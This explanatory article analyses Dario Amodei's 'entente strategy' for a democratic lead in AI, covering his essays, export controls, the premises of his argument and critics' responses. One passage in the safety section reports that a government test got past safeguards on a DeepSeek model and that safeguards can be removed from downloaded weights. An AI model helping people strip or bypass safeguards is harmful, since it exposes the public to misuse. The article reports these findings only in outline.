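# The Entente Strategy: Dario Amodei's Case for a Democratic Lead in AI

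## Amodei's essays and the terms they use

The entente strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, made it in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage in AI, use it to achieve military superiority, and offer AI's benefits to states that join the coalition. Amodei and Anthropic have restated and altered the idea several times since. Much of it depends on Amodei's own definition of "powerful AI" and on the advanced chips that companies need to train their models.

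### Amodei and Anthropic

Before working in AI, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics from Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, according to his official biography. He then worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. As OpenAI's vice president of research, he led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2021 he and other former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic. They worried that OpenAI was not on track to develop AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

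Anthropic makes the Claude family of AI models and earns most of its income from them, including through the Claude chatbot and Claude Code, a tool that writes software. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. By the end of October sales were running at $81 billion a year, according to a company filing summarised in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). About 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026 after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Amodei and his six co-founders together hold about a tenth of the company, a stake worth roughly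 $150 billion according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

People ask Amodei, the head of an AI company, about the balance of power between states partly because his foreign policy rests on a forecast of how fast AI will improve. He has a record on that subject and sees unreleased models before outsiders do. Foreign-policy circles also listen to him. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, hosted him in March 2025 for its *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), on the future of American leadership in AI. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei thanks Richard Fontaine and Jason Matheny, both well known in Washington's security think tanks, for comments on drafts. When he called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, his main competitors answered within days. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and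 promised to copy one of his measures, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

Governments have been harder to persuade. President Trump refused the slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described it as an attempt to preserve Washington's monopoly in advanced technology. Alberto records both reactions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei's next set of proposals, addressed to Congress, met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. His expertise also varies by subject, and he has been fairly open about this. In the 2024 essay he claims professional experience in biology and neuroscience, calls himself an informed amateur in development economics, and hopes that a group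 including experts in international relations will write a better-informed version of the essay.

### The suspicion of self-interest

Amodei's company, Anthropic, stands to gain from some of what he recommends. He asks Washington to tighten export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad. These limits hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'* sourly summarized his position as a call to limit China's chips so that we can live under all-powerful AI with American owners instead of Chinese ones.

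Other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports this charge along with criticism of the company's $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis firm that helps the American immigration service track migrants. The timing of the essays has also raised suspicion. *Policy on the AI Exponential* came out in June 2026, in the same week as a major new Claude model and shortly after Anthropic filed draft papers for its share sale, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Alberto mentions the view that the September essay was a marketing ploy ahead of that sale, but prefers to take Amodei at his word.

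In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation has drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which a company bends its industry's rules to suit itself. In a January 2026 passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he also ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, adding that it was "somewhat awkward" for him to say so.

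He also points to sacrifices Anthropic has made. In a post of 30 November 2026, which Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) reproduces, he says the company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). A six-week delay matters to a company growing this quickly, but it is modest, and Anthropic released two new models in the same month.

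Amodei also treats commercial success as part of Anthropic's mission. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts careful practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, but concedes that its lead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic would therefore act in much the same way out of conviction or commercial interest, and an outsider can't easily tell from its conduct which one is the motive.

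Amodei's interest does not make his argument for the entente strategy wrong, but it matters most where readers have to take his word for a fact. When he argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek had not really caught up with American companies, he compared its model with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he based his claim that it was better partly on companies' internal tests. Outsiders could not fully check either claim.

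### Powerful AI

Many people in the field speak of AGI, artificial general intelligence, a loose label for AI that matches people across the board. Amodei dislikes the term and writes "powerful AI" instead. He has in mind a model that probably resembles today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and that has these six properties:

1. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
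2. It has every channel that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. It can take on a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and carry it out by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
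4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design new ones for its own use.
5. The hardware that trained it can run millions of copies of it, and it can take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, except where the physical world or other software slows it down.
6. The copies can each work on something different, or can collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups of them specially trained for particular jobs.

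To meet the definition, a model must have all six properties at once. A model that proves theorems but can't stay on task for more than an hour would fail, and so would a brilliant model that needs so much computing power that the available hardware could run only a handful of copies. Amodei repeated the list in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, so the definition has stayed the same while his policies have changed.

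Amodei summarizes powerful AI as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The word "country" conveys the number of copies of the AI and their ability to divide up work. "Datacenter" is the part that matters for foreign policy. A datacenter is a building full of computers that has an owner and stands on some government's territory, so it makes sense to ask which states have such a system.

The phrase is a metaphor, and Amodei's numbers for it vary. His definition includes millions of copies, but in January 2026 he asks the reader to imagine 50 million geniuses, and by June the figure is 100 million. The January essay also gives two speeds in the same sentence: AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, and the country takes ten cognitive actions for each one of ours. These figures can't support an argument that needs an exact measure of such a country's power.

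Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows from economics to ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence," meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that is short of planes, for example, gains nothing from more pilots. Extra intelligence can similarly be limited by the time that experiments and construction take, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and human habits, and the limits of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but not the limits of physics.

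Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. In January 2026 he wrote that it could be as little as one to two years away, and in June he thought it likely if present trends held for "only a year or two longer". His earliest date has therefore moved about a year later, which is consistent with the caveats he gave.

### Compute, frontier models and export controls

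Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips, that developers need to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one that is among the most capable at a given time. In a 2026 policy paper on the United States and China, Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models.

The reason is the scaling laws, a regularity that Amodei and his co-founders were among the first to document while at OpenAI. Other things being equal, a model gets smoothly better at a range of cognitive tasks as its developer puts more resources into training it. Amodei illustrates this with invented round numbers in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent, and a $100 million model 60 percent, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points.

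New methods and better hardware shift this curve. An improvement that doubles the value of each unit of compute cuts the cost of the 40 percent model to $5 million, and Amodei guessed in early 2025 that such gains were lowering costs about fourfold every year. In his account, developers put the savings into smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much more. Anthropic's spending fits this account. Khaleej Times reports that the company spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier.

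Export controls restrict access to this ingredient, and the United States has tightened its rules in stages. It banned exports to China of the H100, a leading chip from the American company Nvidia, from the chip's release. The first rules, in 2022, allowed exports of a variant, the H800, but an update in October 2023 banned those too. A third chip, the H20, was still legal to sell to China when Amodei wrote in January 2025, and he wanted the government to ban it.

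At the end of 2026, the newest frontier models include Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. According to a Bulgarian news report, *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) ("Fear of losing control"), AI still cannot design and build its own successor without human help, an ability researchers call full recursive self-improvement. But Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because current models increasingly help build the next ones.

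### The writings in order

- October 2024: *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Amodei on the good that AI could do.
- January 2025: a *Wall Street Journal* opinion article by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, on export controls.
- January 2025: *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a short post by Amodei.
- February 2025: a statement by Amodei on the international AI summit in Paris.
- January 2026: *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay by Amodei on the risks of AI.
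- May 2026: Anthropic's policy paper on two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028.
- June 2026: *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay by Amodei on government policy.
- September 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Amodei on slowing AI development.
- November 2026: *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by Amodei on principles for legislation.

Amodei signed everything here except the May 2026 paper, which Anthropic published as a company. Its scenarios and wording therefore show Anthropic's position, and Amodei's own can only be inferred from them. He co-wrote the newspaper article with Pottinger, whom OODA Loop's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* identifies as a former US deputy national security adviser. The Paris statement carries Amodei's name, but Anthropic issued it.

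The later essays separate Amodei's views from Anthropic's less clearly. Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing frontier models together with the June essay, and in Part 2 Amodei switches between "I" and "we" when he reports what the company has done. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he published Part 2 on 30 November, with Democrats due to take control of both houses of Congress in January. His terms also changed, from "entente" in the 2024 essay to a "global coalition" of democracies by June 2026.

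## The entente strategy as stated in 2024

Amodei first set out the entente strategy in three paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace*. They appear in "Peace and governance", the fourth of the essay's five main parts, after long discussions of biology, mental health and poverty. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later described the 2024 essay as a picture of a civilization that had already dealt with AI's risks. This may be why the three paragraphs contain almost nothing about what could go wrong. It only partly excuses the omission, because the strategy is advice for reaching that civilization, and governments would have to follow it while the risks remained.

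### AI and democracy

Amodei begins by saying he sees "no strong reason" to think that AI will by its nature advance democracy and peace, although he does think it will improve health and reduce poverty. Advances in medicine mostly lead to better health because no opponent is working to defeat each new drug, though he notes that fast-evolving diseases, which can adapt to treatment, could be especially stubborn. In human conflict, both sides can use AI, so a government that uses it to improve its defenses may face an enemy that has used it to improve its attacks. He also worries that AI will improve propaganda and surveillance, both of which autocrats rely on.

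As evidence, Amodei lists past hopes that were disappointed. At the start of the twentieth century, people thought they had put war behind them. After the Cold War, some expected liberal democracy to triumph for good. American policymakers believed free trade would make China more liberal as it grew richer, and early enthusiasts for the internet expected it to weaken dictators. Ahmed and Chorev (2026) make a similar point about trade in *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. They say the assumption that economic openness would soften rivalry between states shaped the post-Cold War era, and they think it has since unravelled.

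These cases support the modest point that nobody should count on prosperity or a new technology to spread democracy unaided. None of them involves AI, so they can't show what AI will do. Amodei goes somewhat further, writing that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" and will take great sacrifice.

Amodei divides the problem into conflict between states and the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each state. The entente strategy is his answer to the first. He wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, partly to keep authoritarian states from overpowering them and partly to prevent human rights abuses within those states. Self-defence alone would justify the first aim. The second commits the coalition to changing how other governments treat their own people, which is a much larger undertaking.

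### The strategy step by step

Amodei calls the strategy his "current guess". He doesn't name the coalition's members or its adversaries, but he mentions China a few lines earlier and expects a "second cold war" with an authoritarian bloc, so he probably has China in mind as the main adversary.

The coalition would start by securing its supply chain. Amodei doesn't explain what this involves, but the supply of advanced chips depends on several countries. American companies design most of the chips, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and a Dutch company builds the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A war, blockade or trade dispute in any of these places could leave the coalition short of chips. Presumably he wants democracies to protect the factories they depend on and build more of them in safer places.

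The coalition would also scale quickly, which to AI companies means training bigger models on more chips and data. The physicist Max Tegmark, replying to Amodei in *The Hopium Wars*, calls the phrase code for racing to build AGI. That reading seems right, since the aim is to be ahead. Amodei sets no limit on the pace here, and he doesn't say which safety tests, if any, should delay the coalition.

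Meanwhile the coalition would block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly through export controls. The coalition can widen its lead by slowing its adversaries as well as by speeding up its own progress. The controls don't have to stop every chip, because if AI is improving fast, an adversary that gets its chips two years late still falls further behind.

With this lead the coalition would achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. He describes no weapons or way of fighting, so readers have had to guess what this would look like. Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news site, thought he wanted an "unbreachable" defence for the West, and found the idea of making the West scarier than its enemies "almost convincing". Amodei asks only for superiority, and a superior military can still suffer terrible losses, especially against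 a nuclear-armed enemy.

Amodei also leaves open what the superiority is for. In one sentence he wants democracies to be strong enough that autocracies can't undermine, conquer or sabotage them, which is ordinary deterrence. In another he hopes that adversaries will give up competing, partly to avoid fighting "a superior foe". That would put pressure on states that may not have attacked anyone, and it requires a more credible threat than deterrence does.

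As the carrot, the coalition would offer a share in the benefits of powerful AI to "a wider and wider group of countries" in return for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As he words it, countries would have to support the strategy, but he doesn't say they must become democracies first.

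The offer fits poorly with the preceding part of the essay, where Amodei writes that it would be a "terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for poor countries, and speaks of dignity and equality as things "we owe to every human being on earth". About a page later, he has the coalition trade the same benefits for political support. He doesn't say what would happen to the people of a poor country whose government turned the offer down. Perhaps he would exempt medicines from the bargain, but he doesn't mention an exemption.

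As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Each country that joins takes its markets and diplomatic support with it, so the remaining countries lose more by staying out. Amodei hopes that eventually even the adversaries will be better off taking "the same bargain as the rest of the world", in which they would stop competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid a fight they would probably lose.

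He does not specify the terms of this last bargain. "Give up competing" could mean that a country stops training frontier models, that it cuts its army, or only that it stops trying to subvert its neighbours. If the bargain covers AI development, someone would have to inspect datacenters in a country that has just conceded defeat, and that country would want some assurance about how the coalition would treat it afterwards.

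### A clear advantage, even a temporary one

Amodei asks for a "clear advantage (even just a temporary one)". This is much weaker than what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which is superiority large enough to dominate the world. A coalition whose models were a year ahead of anyone else's could have a clear advantage even while its adversaries kept their armies, nuclear weapons and a good chance of catching up.

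The later steps of Amodei's strategy seem to require more than the first. An adversary that is behind but expects to catch up in three years could accept the bargain and give up competing for good, or refuse and face three dangerous years. Many governments would refuse. To change their minds, the coalition would have to use its superiority before it ran out or turn it into something longer-lasting. Amodei hopes for the latter, writing that democracies "may be able to parlay their AI superiority into a durable advantage", but he doesn't explain how.

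One possible mechanism is that AI could help build better AI, so that whoever is ahead keeps pulling further ahead. In a footnote, Amodei says this kind of self-improvement will probably happen, but he expects its effect to be smaller than people might imagine because of the limits on what extra intelligence can achieve. He was writing about the speed of scientific progress and didn't apply the point to rivalry between states. If it does apply, a coalition could keep extending its lead in AI but gain less and less from doing so.

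Some readers have paid more attention to the strategy's intended outcome than to the modest lead it calls for. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* praises the essay as unusually sophisticated and concrete, and reads it as envisioning "perhaps even securing the long-term hegemony of Western democracies". Amodei never uses the word "hegemony", and he writes about democracies in general, not Western ones. Still, the magazine has a point, because he calls the outcome he hopes for an "eternal 1991".

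### "Eternal 1991"

Amodei writes that if the strategy works, an optimistic outcome could be an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies have the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, leaving the United States and its allies without a serious rival. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued in a 1989 essay and a 1992 book that liberal democracy might be the endpoint of humanity's ideological development. He meant that no other system could still plausibly claim to be better, not that wars and crises would stop.

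Fukuyama argued that democracy wins mainly because people everywhere come to see it as the most legitimate way to govern themselves. In Amodei's three paragraphs, it wins mainly because democracies have better AI, stronger armies and more to offer. Amodei also believes in the appeal of democratic ideas, and thinks AI could help them spread inside autocracies once democracies are ahead.

At the end of the essay he sounds closer to Fukuyama. He argues that people's intuitions about fairness, cooperation and autonomy are hard to dispute and build on one another, and so tend to lead towards the rule of law and democracy. His example is Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, in which a visitor from a free society beats the emperor of a brutal one at the empire's own game. He writes that humanity was "already headed" towards these values, at least as a statistical tendency. This is in tension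 with his earlier view that the triumph of democracy is perhaps not even likely. The two passages are just about compatible, since democracies could still lose a war even if the long-term tendency is towards democracy.

The dominance that democracies had in 1991 did not last. By Amodei's own account, the world seems headed for a second cold war only about thirty years later, so he needs a reason why dominance built on AI would last longer. The only one he offers is the hope that AI would give democracies a durable advantage. He says that getting there would take close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick. Few people would expect a settlement that depends on such wisdom to last forever.

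### The name and the missing RAND paper

*Entente* is French for "understanding". In diplomacy it usually means an agreement in which states settle their quarrels or promise to consult and cooperate, without binding themselves to fight for one another. An alliance in the strict sense includes a promise to fight, or at least to help, under stated conditions.

The best-known example is the Entente Cordiale, which Britain and France, old colonial rivals, signed on 8 April 1904. France agreed not to obstruct Britain in Egypt, Britain accepted French influence in Morocco, and they settled several smaller disputes, including one over fishing rights off Newfoundland. Neither promised to defend the other. By contrast, Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan required each partner to aid the other if it was at war with more than one power. In 1907 Britain reached an understanding with Russia similar to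 the one it had with France. Together with the existing alliance between France and Russia, this produced the Triple Entente, a counterweight to Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy. When war came in 1914, British ministers could still argue about whether Britain had any duty to fight for France.

The word "entente", meaning a loose understanding, suits part of Amodei's plan, since countries could join his coalition one by one without signing a defence treaty. The name fits poorly in other ways. Tsarist Russia, a member of the Triple Entente, was an autocracy, and the rivalry between the two European blocs ended in a world war. The coalition's core members would also need closer ties than Britain and France had in 1904, because they would have to coordinate their export controls and perhaps share military technology. Amodei doesn't explain why he uses the word, so it would be unfair to draw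 strong conclusions from it.

In footnote 26, Amodei describes "entente strategy" as the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that sets out roughly the same plan. RAND is an American research organization that has advised the US government on defence since the 1940s. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists it among the bodies that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China. Jason Matheny, whom Amodei thanked for comments on his June 2026 essay, was running RAND when the 2024 essay came out.

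Web searches turn up no RAND paper with that title. In September 2025, eleven months after Amodei published the essay, the footnote on his website still described the paper as forthcoming. RAND may have changed the title, shown the paper only to selected readers or dropped it. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark writes that both Amodei and RAND call the strategy the "entente", but he gives no title for a RAND paper and may have relied on the footnote.

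RAND has since published other work on AI strategy, and its researchers don't seem to share a single plan. Mazarr and Agachi draw lessons from six contrasting types of strategy (*Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, 2025). Predd, Baker and colleagues want to turn a polarized argument into concrete proposals, including a security arrangement that keeps competing powers reasonably stable (*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, 2026). Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and stress that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, 2026).

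### The argument as premises

Without the RAND paper, readers have to reconstruct the case for the entente strategy from Amodei's essay alone. It comes to eight premises:

1. Powerful AI gives the states that hold it superior military force and greater wealth. *Amodei argues for the wealth and assumes the force.*
2. AI does not favour democracy by default. *He argues for this.*
3. Democracies can take the lead in powerful AI. *He assumes this.*
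4. Their lead would last long enough for them to use it. *He assumes this.*
5. They would use it to make other states a fair offer. *He mostly assumes this.*
6. Other states, and in the end the adversaries, would accept. *He argues for this, briefly.*
7. The resulting order would be stable and good. *He argues that it would be good, and says little about why it would be stable.*
8. The alternatives are worse. *He argues against only one of them.*

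If all eight premises hold, democracies should form a coalition and try to get ahead in AI. A purely defensive version of the strategy could do without the premises about the offer, its acceptance and the order that follows, because democracies that were ahead in AI might deter an attack even if no other country ever joined them. Only the more ambitious plan, in which the adversaries stop competing and democracies permanently regain the upper hand they had in 1991, needs all eight.

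Amodei argues in detail that powerful AI would bring wealth, or at least the things people want wealth for. He expects it to fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, and hopes, with less confidence, for unprecedented economic growth in poor countries. He doesn't discuss war in comparable detail, or apply his own test, the marginal returns to intelligence, to his coalition's armed forces. That test gives some reason for caution about AI's military benefits, since a military with brilliant AI planners could still have too few missiles.

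Amodei assumes that democracies can lead and focuses on how. He lists what they should do about chips and scaling, but gives no figures for how far ahead they were in October 2024 or how quickly others were catching up. He also assumes that democracies would act together. An American lead becomes a coalition's lead only if the United States shares the technology and its allies accept its export rules.

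A short lead would be a problem on Amodei's own timetable. Most of the benefits he describes would arrive over the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI appears, and he expects even a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish. A coalition with a lead of one or two years would therefore have few finished cures to hand out before the lead ended. It could promise future benefits or offer access to the AI itself, but promises are worth less when the other side doubts they will be kept, and access to the AI would help the recipients catch up.

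Whether the offer is fair depends on the coalition's good character. Amodei admits that injustices happen in democracies "all the time", and proposes that AI could help make courts more impartial and public services easier to use. He doesn't consider that a coalition with overwhelming power might demand more in return for what it offers, or that one member, or one company, might take control of the rest.

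Amodei argues that countries will accept the bargain because they gain more from it than from competing with a stronger opponent. This treats each country as a single bargainer with one set of interests. A ruler may care more about staying in power than about his citizens' health, and Amodei also hopes that the coalition's AI will help dissidents against repressive governments. Even friendly states may hesitate to depend on the coalition for a technology as important as AI. Ahmed and Chorev describe a world in which governments increasingly see deep dependence on others as a weakness.

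Amodei argues that the final order would be good, partly because richer, healthier and better-educated people tend to support democracy and authoritarian governments suffer when information flows freely. He is tentative about this, writing that his ideas for improving government may be "unrealistically utopian". He offers only the hope of a durable advantage as a reason to expect stability.

The argument depends on all eight premises. If each were 80 percent likely and independent of the others, all eight would hold only about 17 percent of the time. They aren't independent, since a longer lead would make the offer more attractive and its acceptance more likely, so the chance could be much higher. A strategy can also be worth trying at poor odds if every alternative is worse, so the argument depends heavily on the last premise.

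Amodei defends the entente strategy by calling AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate". That is a strong reason for democracies not to fall behind, but it leaves out other possibilities. Rival blocs could stay roughly level and deter each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for decades. Governments could agree to limit the most dangerous systems, or build only AI they know how to control, as Tegmark proposes in *The Hopium Wars*. They could also prepare to get through the transition safely whoever is ahead, as Frelinger and Mueller suggest. Amodei doesn't compare any of these with the entente strategy in the 2024 essay, so he shows that an authoritarian lead would be worse than a democratic one, but not that those are the only two options.

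## What the lead is meant to achieve

In the 2024 essay, Amodei wanted democracies to lead in AI so that they could bargain with the rest of the world from a position of strength. He and Anthropic have since given four other reasons for wanting a lead. It could make the democracies dominant for a time, let them contain autocracies, reduce the pressure on companies to skip safety tests, or allow time to build AI more slowly. These aims require leads of different lengths, and building AI more slowly uses up the lead.

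### Bargaining

A lead helps in bargaining when other states want what the leader has, or fear what it could do, and so agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Under Amodei's 2024 proposal, the coalition would demand a great deal of its adversaries, who would have to give up competing. Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper, *2028*, is vaguer about the demands. Anthropic wants democracies to be able to get "favorable terms with authoritarian states" but doesn't spell out the terms. In the more optimistic of the paper's two scenarios, the United States gains leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, which sounds more like a series of negotiations than one final settlement.

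Anthropic also avoids the idea of a final victory. It dislikes the word "race", which suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, and expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" in which adversaries keep competing. But in the same optimistic scenario the lead reinforces itself, so America and its allies keep winning even though the contest has no end. Being ahead makes them more attractive partners, more partners mean a bigger market for American AI and more say over global rules, and the best researchers keep moving to where the best models are.

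### A unipolar period

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei predicted that the world of 2026 and 2027 would be either unipolar, with one state or alliance without an equal, or bipolar, with two rivals of similar strength. He expected the outcome to depend on whether China could get millions of advanced chips.

If China got the chips, both countries would have powerful AI, but Amodei doubted that they would stay balanced. Even with equally good AI, China could put more of its talent, money and attention into military uses. With its large industrial base, it might then take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". If China didn't get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have powerful AI, at least for a while. Amodei admitted that nobody knew how long this would last, but suggested that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because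 AI can help make smarter AI. In the 2024 essay, he had expressed the same hope without giving that reason.

In a footnote, Amodei describes the aim more modestly. He wants everyone, including China, to enjoy the benefits of AI in science and medicine, and only wants to stop authoritarian countries "from gaining military dominance". Rough equality between the two sides would normally be enough for that. He needs a unipolar world only because he thinks equality in AI would favor China, a claim he defends in two sentences without figures. The claim isn't obvious, because the United States spends far more on its armed forces than China does and has richer allies, so equality in AI might leave the military balance roughly unchanged.

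A few weeks earlier, Amodei and Pottinger had urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world" in The Wall Street Journal's *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025). Others at Anthropic have also argued for a lead. In March 2025 the company called for "decisive action to maintain technological leadership", according to Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic official, planned to tell a congressional subcommittee that the country should "maintain and extend America's compute advantage", the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic official to testify on how US can lead on AI* reported. More compute could serve any of the five jobs, so these statements don't show whether Amodei's colleagues share his larger hopes.

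### Containing autocracies

By January 2026, Amodei wanted the lead to do more than protect democracies from attack. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that a coalition with "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself against autocracies and also "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses". Cold War containment mainly meant stopping Soviet power from spreading, while Amodei's version also targets what autocracies do within their own borders. He wants democracies to outclass autocracies militarily and democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

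Amodei argues that a balance of power would not protect people from their own governments. Several powers might each have powerful AI, with none able to conquer the others, and each could still use it to repress its own population. He compares this to the rival empires of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Today's autocrats depend on soldiers, police and censors who sometimes refuse orders, and AI could end that dependence. This is probably Amodei's best argument against settling for deterrence, but it commits the coalition to containing even autocracies that threaten none of their neighbours.

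Amodei then wants an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. Democracies would first accept limits on their own governments, then use that precedent to persuade others. He would treat some uses of powerful AI for mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons, as crimes against humanity. Unlike predominance, a taboo doesn't require any country to accept another's leadership. Governments that distrust each other can all support a ban on chemical weapons, for example. But someone would have to find out what a closed state was doing with its surveillance computers, and Amodei doesn't say who would do this or how.

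Amodei also considers "an even stronger version", in which people can no longer accept autocracy as a form of government once powerful AI exists. He compares autocracy to feudalism, which became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He presents this as a position someone could hold, so calling it his policy would be unfair. However, he does not object to it, and Chinese officials who read the passage could reasonably conclude that the head of a leading American AI company might want their government gone.

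### The coalition of June 2026

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes the coalition that would do the containing, in much more detail than he had in 2024. Its members would do six things together:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- coordinate their safety rules, so that companies face compatible standards, and work together to catch terrorists who misuse AI;
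- spread AI's economic benefits, for example by approving new drugs under common rules;
- defend one another, with enough cyberdefences, drones and secure computing for all;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home;
- help one another through unemployment crises, which can spread across borders.

Members would promise to defend one another, so the coalition would be an alliance in the strict sense, and the looser word "entente" would no longer fit. It would start with like-minded democracies and later admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Amodei says each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, but that can't be quite right, because the standards cover how a government watches its own citizens and who can switch off its weapons.

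Amodei still proposes the carrot-and-stick approach of 2024, and ideally the whole world would join the coalition. If some regimes remain committed to repression, the coalition will be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" them. He wants the most powerful nations to be democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven repression". This fallback is milder than anything in the January essay, and an autocracy that tightly restricted its use of AI could perhaps satisfy him.

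### Safety

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic suggests that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and argues that this would make AI development safer. If Chinese companies are level with American ones, or only a few months behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models sooner and skip precautions, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. With the longer lead, China would not match an American breakthrough in 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies would have some "breathing room" to set rules.

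Anthropic adds that Chinese companies take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI developers had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used a common technique for bypassing safeguards on one of DeepSeek's models, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, against 8 percent for the American models tested for comparison. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can remove any safeguards. This evidence shows that some Chinese models were easier to misuse, but not that American companies would become more careful if China fell further behind.

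The companies might not, because they are also racing one another. Amodei wrote in November that America's leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company with a two-year lead over China would still have an American competitor just behind it. Amodei answers in the January essay that democracies can manage the race between their own companies through laws and industry standards. That seems reasonable, but managing the race would then depend mostly on the laws, and the lead over China would help mainly by removing a popular argument against passing them.

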